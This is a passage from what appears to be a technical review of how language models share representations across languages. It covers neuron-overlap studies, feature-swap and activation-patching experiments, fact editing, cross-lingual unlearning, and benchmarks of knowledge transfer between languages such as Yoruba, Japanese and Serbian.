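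Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, report that sharing between languages has risen steadily over time. They tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German. They define a neuron as one row or column in the model's tables of parameters. A neuron belongs to a language if setting it to zero noticeably changes the model's internal output for every sentence in a sample from that language. Neurons that belong to all six languages count as shared. A language's other neurons count as exclusive to it, even if they also belong to one or two other languages. The main score is the number of shared neurons divided by the average number of exclusive neurons per language.

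Both kinds are rare, each making up roughly 0.3% of all neurons. When the researchers grouped models of the same family and similar size, such as Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the shared ratio rose with each generation. Within the groups, it also correlated with scores on multilingual tests of knowledge and mathematics, at 0.92 on average. The Qwen groups have at most three models each, so a correlation that high can easily occur by chance. The agreement between groups is more persuasive than the figure itself.

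These results are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because size is roughly constant within each group. If anything, they show that sharing between languages can grow substantially without more parameters.

Chen and colleagues also tested how much the shared neurons matter. They switched off the shared and exclusive neurons separately and compared how much worse the model became at predicting text, per neuron removed. In older models such as LLaMA-1-7B and the Qwen1.5 series, the two kinds mattered about equally. In the Qwen2.5 series, removing shared neurons often did several orders of magnitude more damage. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign of abstract thought that doesn't depend on any language. But the damage could also come from removing neurons that a model needs for text of any kind, for example to keep track of position. Such neurons would count as shared even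 if they had no connection with meaning. The shared ratio has no equivalent of a random baseline that could rule this out.

The ratio has another weakness, similar to the problem with Serbian in the smallest Gemma model. A neuron must respond consistently to Swahili and Thai to count as shared. A model that performs poorly in Swahili may have few neurons that respond consistently to it, and the shared set can't be larger than the set for any one language. If a later generation improves in Swahili, the ratio can rise even if the model processes English, French and German exactly as before.

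The researchers chose Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B as examples of models in which shared neurons have low, medium and high importance, respectively. Importance rises with size across these models, and a newer generation can't explain the increase because the 8B model belongs to the earlier release. But this comparison covers only three models, and the study stops at 9 billion parameters because the researchers lacked the computing power for larger ones.

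The amount of training text has its own effect. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned a single language, measuring how far two of them agree on which pairs of sentences are similar. Agreement rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, while agreement for mismatched sentences stayed near zero. More text can therefore make independently learned representations of two languages more alike, but because the models were separate, the result doesn't show that a single model has merged two languages.

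The tokenizer also affects how much languages overlap. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compares tokenizers built for 419 languages, 20, five and a single pair. The vocabulary is fixed at about 64,000 tokens, so each language gets a larger share when the tokenizer covers fewer languages. After 30 billion tokens of training, similarity between languages in the early layers generally rose with a language's share of the vocabulary, though not with every increase. If two models differ in both size and tokenizer, an effect of the tokenizer could therefore be mistaken for an effect of size.

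### What English, Russian and Serbian gain from size

The Gemma-3 results show little benefit from size for languages with plenty of training text. Karne's smaller study compares how much a sentence overlaps with its paraphrase and with an unrelated sentence in the same language and script. For English, the gap between the two was 0.28 in both the 270M and 27B models and hardly changed in between. For Serbian, it rose from 0.10 to 0.29 in Latin script and from 0.17 to 0.29 in Cyrillic, about the same level as English. Most of that gain came by 4B.

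The later study also examines this question through individual features. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically written labels described content. The miss rate is the share of cases in which such a feature failed to fire on another version of the sentence. The table compares the three models at similar relative depths. The same model wrote all the labels, and results for the two Serbian scripts are averaged.

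| Version of the sentence | Depth in the model | 1B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian | about a quarter | 14% | 23% | 20% |
| Serbian | about half | 36% | 20% | 22% |
| Serbian | about two thirds | 37% | 26% | 22% |
| Serbian | about seven eighths | 54% | 33% | 26% |
| Russian original | about seven eighths | 14% | 14% | 13% |
| English paraphrase | about seven eighths | 6% | 10% | 8% |

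In the later layers, the Serbian miss rate falls by half between the smallest and the largest model. The English and Russian rates barely change, partly because Karne selected features that respond to English and Russian. At half depth, all the improvement comes between 1B and 12B. At a quarter depth, the 1B model has the lowest miss rate, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 8% to 27%. Each model also has its own set of features, so the percentages for different sizes describe different features.

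The Haiku comparison seems to contradict this, because the overlap more than doubled even though French and Chinese are common languages. The smaller Anthropic model may have been weak even in those languages, as Gemma-3-270M was in Serbian. Differences in training or in the dictionaries could also explain the increase.

Even the Serbian gains may not come from parameters alone. Developers often train the larger models in a family on more text, as Google did with Gemma-3, so the 27B model was probably trained on more Serbian than the 1B model. None of these studies tests a rare language while varying only the number of parameters. Serbian is also a favourable case because it is closely related to Russian, so a model can apply what it has learned from Russian text. A rare language without a close relative that is widely written might gain less.

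Greater size also did not remove the disadvantage of the rarer script. At the deepest layers in the table, features missed Serbian Cyrillic more often than Serbian Latin in all three models, by 9 percentage points at 1B, 9 at 12B and 8 at 27B. Because the miss rate fell for both scripts while the gap barely changed, the Cyrillic rate rose from 1.18 times the Latin rate in the smallest model to 1.36 times in the largest.

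## Testing whether shared features do the work

A feature can be active in two languages without affecting the model's answer in either. Suppose the same feature fires on "London" and on "Лондон". The model may use it to answer questions about the city in both languages, or it may rely only on other features. The overlap score is the same either way, because it measures only which features are active in both languages.

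Researchers can tell the two cases apart with an intervention, in which they change only part of the model's internal state or weights and see what happens to the output. For example, while the model reads a Russian question about London, they could replace its London features with Paris features collected from English text. If the model uses the same features in both languages, it should answer in Russian about Paris. If it has separate representations linked by translation, as in picture (c), the English features should have little effect. Researchers have run versions of this test on adjectives, everyday nouns and facts about people.

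### One working feature out of 22

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested features that seem to start a translation. They gave Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B translation requests in four set-ups: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either Chinese or English. In each set-up, they kept the features that were often and strongly active at certain points in the prompt and whose removal shifted the model's internal state in a consistent direction. In each model, 22 features met these criteria in all four set-ups (the identical number is a coincidence).

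The researchers then removed or doubled each feature and measured translation quality with COMET, an automatic score. A feature that starts translation should raise quality when doubled and lower it when removed. In each model, only one of the 22 features clearly did both. Doubling Gemma 2's feature raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four set-ups, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. The effect had the expected direction in all 23 combinations of languages and instructions tested with Gemma 2 and in nearly all of them with Gemma 3, though several of Gemma 3's gains were too small to be statistically significant.

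Most of the other features had small or inconsistent effects, but removing one of them from Gemma 3 lowered the score by 10 to 20 points. Doubling it also lowered the score, so the model relies on it for something other than starting a translation. The researchers tested the features only one at a time. If several features have the same function, removing one may change little because the others still perform it, so the study probably undercounts the features that matter. Even so, being active in every set-up was a poor guide to what a feature does.

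The successful feature helps control whether the model translates. When Gemma 2 was instructed in English to translate from English to Chinese, it failed to produce a translation 35.6% of the time. Doubling the feature reduced this to 21.9%, and removing it raised it to 52.9%. The model therefore has a feature that helps trigger a cross-language task, but this is little evidence about whether it represents the content of the text, such as a city, in a shared way.

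### Three swaps in "the opposite of small"

Lindsey and colleagues tested how Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The task has three parts: an operation (finding the opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language. They labelled and grouped the features, then replaced each part separately by intervening on whole groups, which reduces the risk that the remaining features in a group make up for a missing one.

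- To change the operation, they took a group of synonym features from an English prompt that asked for a synonym of "small". In each of the three prompts, they suppressed the features for opposites at the last token and inserted the synonym features. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt.
- To change the operand, they took heat-related features from an English prompt about "hot". They substituted these for the size-related features at "small", "petit" or "小". The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt.
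- To change the output language, they replaced the early features that detect the prompt's language with those for another language. The model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

The first two swaps are good evidence against picture (c), at least for these words. Features collected from English text redirected the model's answer in Chinese, although the English and Chinese words share no tokens. The third swap shows that the model represents the language separately, as picture (b) predicts.

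However, the synonym features had to be six times as strong as they were in their original prompt. Activations that high are unnatural, so the swap is better evidence of what the features can make the model do than of how much it normally relies on them. The change took effect at about four times the original strength in all three languages, which supports the idea that the features are shared, because features specific to English should have needed a larger increase in French and Chinese. A large random disturbance would also be unlikely to produce a correct Chinese synonym.

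The feature counts weaken the claim that the three languages use the same mechanism in every detail. An overlap score would treat all 20 features active in all three prompts as fully shared, but only 10 of them appeared in all three simplified diagrams. Some of the others may have narrowly missed the cut-off, which would exaggerate the difference. But because the researchers swapped whole groups of features, we can't tell whether the same features produced the effect in each language.

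The example was also chosen from the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Because their technique guarantees that some changes inside the model match the diagram, they treat the change in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

Swapping the output language may not work as well between closely related languages. *Language Defaults Before Content* describes attempts to do this by removing features associated with one language and adding features associated with the other. None of the features identified changed the output language, with either a small or a large dictionary and at a steering strength of either 1 or 4. When the target was English, the language changed in 76% of cases at the same layer. A model may therefore store the choice between two related languages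 in a form that a few dictionary features don't capture.

### Copying a concept from one translation to another

Activation patching does not use the dictionary. Gidi and colleagues patched single attention heads, but researchers can also copy the whole activation at one token from one run of a model into another. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) did this with Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model, while it translated single words.

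Dumas and colleagues had a model translate the German word for "book" into Italian in one run and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in another. They copied the activation at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at any of the first 12 layers, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Copying it at the next few layers made the model answer "lemon" in Italian, and copying it from about layer 16 onwards made it answer "book" in Italian. The model thus determines the output language before the word's meaning, and the copied activation can change the language without changing the meaning. Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts, so the order may depend on the task.

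These results fit two explanations. The model may have one concept of a book and combine it with the output language. Or it may have a German version, a French version and so on, with a separate conversion for each pair of languages. To distinguish them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for the same word in several languages. If each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average over *k* languages is

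mean activation = **z**(concept) + [**z**(language 1) + … + **z**(language *k*)] / *k*

If languages share a concept, averaging its representations across languages preserves the concept and blends only the language-specific parts. If each language has its own version of the concept, the average is a mixture that the model hasn't learned to convert, and translation should get worse.

The researchers averaged the model's activations for "book" across prompts with five input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian). They then replaced the activation for the French word for "lemon" with this average. The model output the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when the activation came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this increase, so the improvement does not come just from smoothing out differences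 between prompts.

Dumas and colleagues saw the same improvement in several other models, including Llama 2 70B. The shared concepts were therefore already present at 7 billion parameters, although the test doesn't measure whether the larger model shares more. The test used simple nouns, and names might behave differently.

A third explanation, which averaging can't exclude, is that the model translates through English. If it first converted every foreign word into English, the German, Dutch and Chinese activations would all represent the English word "book", and their average would work as well as the average of a language-neutral concept. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to disable whatever is specifically English in the model. If the model could still translate from French to Chinese, the shared representation would not depend on English. If it couldn't, but its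 other abilities survived, it would probably be translating through English.

*LangFIR* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the two features most specific to each language from Llama 3.1 8B. For most languages, this made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected its predictions in other languages. Removing the English features had almost no effect even on English, possibly because information about English is spread over many features and mixed with general concepts.

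Researchers can also test this by changing the training data. The models retrained for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* developed shared representations even without a dominant language. But Llama 2 could still rely on English, because its training text was overwhelmingly English.

### Changing a fact in one language

The interventions described so far change a model's activations while it processes a single prompt. Researchers can also change its weights to test whether it stores a fact once or several times. A model that correctly gives Alan Turing's birthplace in English and Russian is consistent across the two languages, but it might have learned the fact twice.

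Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, tested whether models share facts across languages. They took facts that a model knew in one language, edited its weights so that it gave false answers in that language, and asked about the same facts in the other languages. If a false answer also appeared in another language, they counted the fact as shared. They tested models with 7 billion parameters, using 13 languages in seven scripts and editing 500 known facts per language.

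The models' factual knowledge was much more consistent across languages than it was shared, as measured by whether edits made in one language carried over to another. BLOOM, the most multilingual model, had the highest averages for pairs of languages with different scripts. When it got a fact right in one language of such a pair, it also got it right in the other 36% of the time, but only 8.4% of successful edits carried over. For pairs that share a script, Mistral had the highest averages, at 54.7% for consistency and 37.6% for edits. Models were more consistent between Cyrillic-script and Latin-script languages than among Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, yet edits carried over better among those three.

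Ifergan and colleagues conclude that script is a dominant factor in whether languages share a fact, but shared spelling could make script seem more important than it is. "Alan Turing" is spelled the same way in English, French and Italian, so an edit tied to those tokens would work in all three. Many answers are also spelled the same way. An edit that makes the model more likely to write the false answer "Paris" would work in French as well as English, but the Russian test requires "Париж". Some of the transfer within a script may come from shared tokens instead of a shared representation of the person or the city.

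An edit that fails to carry over to another language doesn't prove separate storage either, because there may be several ways to change an answer in one language, and some may affect other languages more than others do. The main editing method changes weights in the middle layers. The three editing methods gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.87, so the script pattern is less likely to be specific to one method. The models are old and fairly small, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest.

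### Forgetting in one language

Unlearning is a related test in which developers train a model to stop giving certain facts, for example to protect someone's privacy. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reviews existing studies and reports that forgetting in one language often carries over to others incompletely, unevenly and more in one direction than the other. Most of this evidence comes from TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Because these authors don't exist, a model can only have learned about them from the researchers' own training.

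In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (January 2026) translated TOFU into four other languages and added versions of the Hindi and Chinese text in Latin letters. They tried seven unlearning methods. The score is a p-value, and anything above 0.1 counts as successful forgetting on TOFU. Only their own method, UNLEARN, passed in languages other than the one used for unlearning. The other methods also failed when both unlearning and testing were in English in the main multilingual models, which weakens the contrast. UNLEARN finds the directions in the model's weights that are tied to the facts and removes them. The table gives UNLEARN's results for Llama 3.

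| Language of unlearning | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi, Devanagari | Hindi, Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.197 | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.174 |
| Hindi, Devanagari | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.154 | 0.090 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.112 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.187 |

A model made to forget facts in English also forgets them in Hindi written in Latin letters, but not in Hindi written in Devanagari. In the other direction, forgetting in Latin-letter Hindi barely carries over to English, and forgetting in Devanagari Hindi does not. The language and the facts are the same in both versions of Hindi, so the difference must come from the script or from how well the model handles each version. As in the editing experiments, the spelling of names could contribute, because the authors' names probably look more alike when both texts use Latin letters.

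Lizzo and Heck also separated the directions shared by all the languages from those specific to each language. Removing the shared directions made the model forget the facts in every language but keep most of its general ability. Removing one language's own directions caused forgetting mainly in that language. This is direct evidence for picture (b) at the level of weights. It also suggests that the model needs both kinds of direction to recall a fact in a given language, since removing either kind makes it forget the fact in that language.

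Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, reached a more negative conclusion in the same month. They taught Aya-Expanse 8B the TOFU facts in ten languages, made it forget two authors in one language and measured the probability of the correct answers in all ten. Forgetting stayed mostly in the language used for unlearning, but unlearning in English reduced the probability of correct answers in Russian to 0.38 of its earlier value, and unlearning in Russian reduced the probability in English to 0.20. Transfer was somewhat stronger between languages with similar syntax, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40.

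The probability of correct answers about the *other* authors also fell, in a similar pattern across languages, so some of the transfer is general damage rather than forgetting. The model had also learned every fact separately in all ten languages, which could have led it to store several copies.

By contrast, when Farashah and colleagues trained the model in English to unlearn stereotypes by answering "Unknown" instead of choosing one, it chose fewer stereotypes in every language they tested. This may be because a learned "Unknown" response spreads across languages more easily than the loss of a particular fact.

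Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, avoided the problem of multiple copies by teaching each model the facts in only one language. They then made it forget some of those facts in a second language and asked about them in a third, using every combination of English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores after it learned the facts in one language and unlearned them in English. The scores measure how often its answers match the truth, out of 100.

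| Language of teaching and testing | Score before | Change after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 90 | −41 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 |

The Turkish result is surprising because the model scored only 11 in English on the facts it had learned in Turkish, yet unlearning them in English removed more than half of its score in Turkish. The English questions must have had some connection to the Turkish facts inside the model, even though it could rarely use that connection to answer in English. Turkish is unrelated to English, while Russian is a distant relative, so script again seems to matter more than language family. But an author's name is likely to be spelled the same way in English, German and Turkish, and the model may have learned to refuse questions containing that name.

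To study how unlearning works, Xiang and colleagues also compared the model's activations before and after it. They found that activations in the early and middle layers pointed in nearly the same directions, while those in later layers changed. They then used English questions about other authors to calculate the average change from unlearning, and subtracted it from the model's activations. This recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B. It also recovered knowledge in other languages, although the correction was calculated only from English questions.

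Much of the knowledge was therefore still in the model, and unlearning had mainly blocked its output. This limits what we can learn about shared storage from such experiments. If a model stops giving a fact in English after unlearning but still gives it in Chinese, it may have two copies of the fact, or one copy and a block that affects only the English answer.

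## Whether a fact learned about an entity in one language is available in another

A model that can name France's capital in English but not in Japanese may still have stored the fact only once, because recalling a fact takes several steps and any of them can fail in just one language. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three steps.

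1. The model recognises the subject, by connecting the Japanese name フランス to what it knows about France. This step fails if the name is unfamiliar or the model confuses it with another.
2. It retrieves the attribute, here the capital. This fails if the model never learned the fact, or learned it in a way that only the English name calls up.
3. It produces the answer in the language of the question. This fails if the model arrives at Paris but can't write the name in Japanese.

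The user sees a wrong answer in each case, so researchers can locate the failure only by comparing tasks that share some of these steps but not others.

### Entity alignment and consistency

Liu and colleagues compared recalling a fact with translating the names in it. Translation needs the first and third steps but not the second. They used 2,619 facts of 20 types in 17 languages and eight scripts, and tested 12 models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from four families (Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2).

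Entity alignment is a model's ability to map an entity's name in one language to its name in another. The researchers scored it for each pair of languages as the share of names that the model translated correctly, averaged over both directions. They did this separately for subjects (France) and objects (Paris). Cross-lingual consistency is how often a model gives the same correct fact in both languages:

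consistency = facts correct in both languages / facts correct in at least one

Consistency is measured with the Jaccard formula again, applied to correct answers instead of active features. Across the 136 pairs of languages, it correlated with subject alignment at more than 0.7 in every model, and with object alignment at more than 0.5. The stronger correlation with subject alignment makes sense, because a model has to recognise the subject before it can retrieve facts about it. But differences in how much of each language a model has read could explain part of both correlations more simply. For example, a model that has read little Hebrew will be bad at translating Hebrew names and at recalling facts in Hebrew.

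The results for individual facts are harder to explain in this way. Liu and colleagues called a fact aligned if the model could translate its subject or object in at least one direction. Fewer than 10% of unaligned facts were correct in both languages, compared with 35% of all facts for Gemma-3-1B. Alignment often wasn't enough, though, since Gemma-3-12B aligned over 99% of the facts but got only 64% right in both languages. Some of the rest are facts the model doesn't know in either language, so language doesn't explain the whole gap.

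The consistency formula leaves out facts that are wrong in both languages. The table gives the averages for each family and the scores after the researchers added the subject's English name in brackets, as in "フランス (France)".

| Family and sizes | Consistency | With the English name added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B, 4B, 12B) | 0.51, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.60, 0.77, 0.83 |
| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B) | 0.54, 0.68, 0.74 | 0.63, 0.77, 0.82 |
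| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 0.49, 0.60, 0.67 | 0.56, 0.68, 0.73 |
| OLMo 2 (1B, 7B, 13B) | 0.27, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.28, 0.46, 0.55 |

Consistency rises with size in all four families, but it would rise somewhat with accuracy even if the languages shared nothing. If correct answers in two languages were independent, a model with accuracy *p* in each would have an expected consistency of *p*/(2 − *p*). Gemma's average accuracy was 0.51 at 1B and 0.73 at 12B, so its expected consistency by chance rises from 0.34 to 0.57, almost as large an increase as in the measured score. Applying the same correction as for feature overlap leaves an increase from about 0.26 to 0.48. Even the corrected scores may overstate how much the languages share, because a model could easily learn a famous fact separately in every language.

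### What the English name adds

Adding the English name helped every model. The gains were especially large for languages in non-Latin scripts, where the name in the question shares no tokens with its English form. Replacing the original name with the English one worked less well and made the smallest OLMo model less consistent.

Liu and colleagues report that the benefit shrinks with size in the three multilingual families, and they infer that larger models already align names better. Gemma's percentage gain falls from 17.3% at 1B to 6.2% at 12B. The pattern is weaker in absolute terms, with Llama gaining 0.09, 0.09 and 0.08, and Qwen 0.07, 0.08 and 0.06. Larger models also have less room to improve, so these figures are only modest evidence that size solves the problem of recognising names.

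In OLMo, which was trained mostly on English text, the gain grows from 0.01 to 0.16. A likely reason is that the larger versions store more facts in English but can't retrieve them when the entity's name is given in another language.

The improvement suggests that many failures happen at the first step. It doesn't prove that the model failed to recognise the original name, because the English name may be a stronger cue for the same fact. The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens. The correct answer ranked higher in several languages when the prompt contained the English name. The English name therefore made the answer easier to reach, but the rankings don't show whether the model represents the two names the same way.

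Translation accuracy has a similar limit as a measure of alignment. A model with separate representations linked by translation, picture (c), could translate every name perfectly, while a model with a single representation could fail because it misspells the name in Hebrew. The test of whether two names in Marathi belong to the same person showed that a model's activations can contain much more information than its answers reveal. Translating the object and answering the question also require the model to write the same word, so a spelling problem lowers both scores and makes them look more closely related.

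### Facts that appear in only one language

A model can give the same answer in two languages because it learned the fact separately in each, which is why researchers ran the editing experiments. Another way to avoid this problem is to test facts that the model has probably seen in only one language.

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 384 questions, each translated from its source language into 11 others. The questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of the 12 languages, such as one about Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. The transfer score is the share of questions answered correctly in the source language that the model also answers correctly in another language. GPT-4o scored 67.0%, Gemini 2.0 Pro 65.0% and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B 40.3%. A later blog post, *ECLeKTic* (Goldman and Shaham, 2025), reports 77.0%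 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Script again made a large difference. For Gemini 2.0 Pro, every fact available in German was also available in Indonesian, an unrelated language written in the same alphabet, but only 23.5% of the facts available in Portuguese were also available in Japanese. Shared spelling may explain part of this, as in the editing experiments, since "Tobias Meister" is written identically in German and Indonesian.

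Gemini 2.0 Flash had a transfer score of 62.3% when given the question alone, and 64.4% when also advised to use its knowledge from other languages. Naming the source language raised the score to 70.0%, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article in that language raised it to 75.8%. The title often contains the entity's original name, so this gain resembles the one from adding English names. When the prompt contained the relevant passage in the source language, the score was 96.0%. The model could therefore understand the question, read the other language and translate the answer, so its main difficulty was retrieving the fact from memory.

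Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, confirm that newer models can use a document in another language. They gave each model an English and a non-English Wikipedia article, and only the non-English one contained the answer. The five models that they class as closed-source, including GPT-5.5, did about equally well with questions in either language. Three open 8-billion-parameter models did 12 to 18 percentage points worse when the question was in English. When the researchers changed the English article to contradict the other one, the models tended to follow the article in the language of the question. Two people who ask the same question in different languages can therefore get different answers, even when the model is given both articles.

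### Does transfer improve with size?

Goldman and colleagues also tested seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to about 72 billion parameters. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters and then gained only about seven points. Larger models kept answering more questions correctly in both languages, mainly because they knew more facts in the source language.

Even this levelling off may overstate how well larger models transfer facts between languages. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, point out that the transfer score depends on how reliably a model knows a fact. A model that answers every question correctly half the time, whatever the language, has no language gap. Yet its transfer score would be 50%, because half of its correct answers in the source language would be paired with a wrong answer in the other language. If its reliability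 rose to 90% in every language, its transfer score would also rise to 90%.

They therefore asked each question ten times per language and recorded how often the model was right. Their hardness-adjusted transfer score is the slope *m* of the best-fitting line

success rate in the other language = *m* × success rate in the source language

A slope of 1 means that the model does equally well in both. On the ECLeKTic questions, OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS 20B and 120B had ordinary transfer scores of 53.5% and 61%, but both had a slope of about 0.82. The larger model had more knowledge but was no better at transferring it across languages. In the Gemma 3 family, the slope on these questions also levelled off while accuracy kept rising. But on a multiple-choice test that requires reasoning, the slope rose from 0.58 at 1B to 0.77 at 27B. Size seems to help more with reasoning in another language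 than with recalling a rare fact.

### Adding facts to training and taking them out

*LiveCLKTBench* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) tests whether facts a model learns in one language are available in another, using English, French, Spanish, Japanese and Mandarin. It uses films, songs and sports matches from after the model was trained, because a fact missing from the Japanese Wikipedia may still appear elsewhere in Japanese. It discards any that the model already recognises, trains the model further on documents in one language, and then asks multiple-choice questions in others.

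Average transfer scores for six fairly small models ranged from 57% for OLMo 2 7B to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures overstate transfer, because each question has four options and some are easy to guess. One question is about the theme of a song's lyrics, with "love and longing" among the options. Scores on sports results, which are harder to guess, were only 47% to 64%. Transfer was weaker for Japanese and Mandarin, and often worse from English to Japanese than from Japanese to English. Larger models did better in every family, but the gains diminished as the models grew.

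The reverse experiment removes facts from the training text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained several copies further on Persian. For some copies, they used Persian text with information about the subjects of 500 facts removed. Each copy then chose from five similar answers, so guessing would score 20%. The table covers only facts the model got right in English.

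| Persian training text | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| Complete | 59.7% |
| Without sentences that name both subject and object | 48.9% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 39.9% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 61.6% |

The last row rules out the smaller amount of text as the reason for the drop. Removing only the sentences that state a fact is not enough, presumably because the model can infer it from neighbouring sentences. With every mention of the subject removed, the model still scores about 12 points above the copy with no Persian training, compared with 32 points for the copy trained on the complete text. So some knowledge learned in English is available in Persian, but most of what looks like transfer in the ordinary model comes from Persian text.

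The model scored the remaining 12 points even though it had never seen these Persian names in its Persian training. It may have connected them to the English names through their sound, or used hints in the name about where a person came from. Familiarity with the name alone did not help. Accuracy fell further, to 35.6%, when neutral sentences that contained the name but no relevant facts replaced the removed ones.

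Transfer depended heavily on how often the entity appeared in the English text. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions barely transferred, while the transfer rate for subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions was 46% to 51%. Oji and colleagues also report weaker transfer for subjects from the Persian-speaking world (25.0%) than for globally known ones (41.5%), but the 25.0% figure rests on only about 24 facts because the model knew so few of them in English. The study tested only one small model size and one pair of languages, so it remains unclear whether a larger model would need less Persian text.

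### Unknown facts and unreachable ones

In recent tests, much larger models still answer questions more accurately in some languages than in others. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) tested 30 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 3,300 quiz questions in six European languages. Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than the 8B version in every language, but the gap between the best and worst languages was 8 percentage points for both. In the Apertus family, the gap grew from 4 points at 8B to 7 at 70B. All six languages use the Latin alphabet, so differences in script can't explain these gaps.

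If a model's scores differ between languages, it could know a fact but be unable to reach it in some of them. Low scores in every language could mean that it never learned the fact. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations by varying both the language and the country. They wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics and asked them about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models in English and in Yoruba, the language in which they did worst overall.

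| Country in the question | English | Yoruba | Share of English accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% | 44% |
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 11.2% | 44% |

In English, the models score about 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on those about the other two countries, a gap in knowledge because the language is the same. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge matters more than language, since switching to Yoruba lowers accuracy on the Nigerian questions by only 9 points. But accuracy on those questions is already low in English, so it has less room to fall. In Yoruba, the models lose almost the same proportion of their English accuracy for all three countries, a little under half, whether or not they know the country's statistics well.

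The models can certainly identify Nigeria, so a model may lack facts about an entity it can identify. When asked in English about all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 96% of questions on culture and 98% on politics, but only 26% on official statistics.

The researchers also asked the Nigerian questions in the local languages and requested answers in English. Accuracy changed by less than two points in every language, so writing the answer in the local language was not the obstacle. They take this to mean that the models lack these facts. That is true of most of the facts, but not of those a model gives when asked in English. For those, the failure must come earlier, in understanding the question or retrieving the fact.

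Parameter count was a poor predictor of how much a model's score dropped from English to Yoruba. On the Nigerian questions, Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, fell from 17% to 2%. N-ATLaS, an 8-billion-parameter model adapted to Nigerian languages, fell from 15% to 8%, and Claude Opus 5 fell from 28% to 24%. With 100 questions, a difference of a few points could be chance, but Mistral's 15-point drop is too large for that. The kind of text a model learned from probably affects the size of the drop more than its parameter count does.

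The best evidence that models store facts they fail to recall comes from letting them switch languages. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) instructed models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o to reason in a different language before answering, without giving them any new information. On facts about well-documented entities, accuracy in Japanese was 39.3% when the model answered directly, 52.6% when it reasoned in Japanese first, and 67.2% when it translated the question into English, reasoned in English and translated the answer back.

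English was not always the best language for the model to reason in. On the ECLeKTic questions, transfer rose by 6 points when the model reasoned in the language of the question, by 9 when it reasoned in English, and by 15 when it first worked out where the fact came from and then chose a language. If all of an entity's names led to one fully merged concept, the choice of language should make little difference once the model had understood the question. Some of the benefit may come from better reasoning in a more familiar language, but that doesn't explain why a model would recall a Japanese fact better in Japanese than in English.

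## Why training sometimes merges presentations and sometimes does not

A model that recalls a Japanese fact better when it reasons in Japanese has learned at least some things separately for each language. The usual argument is that this should be rare because a model has a fixed number of parameters. If it stores the location of London once, in a form that English, French and Russian text can all use, it has parameters left over for reducing its other errors, so training should favor sharing. Leino and Tiedemann suggest limited capacity as one possible reason why their English–Finnish models share representations.

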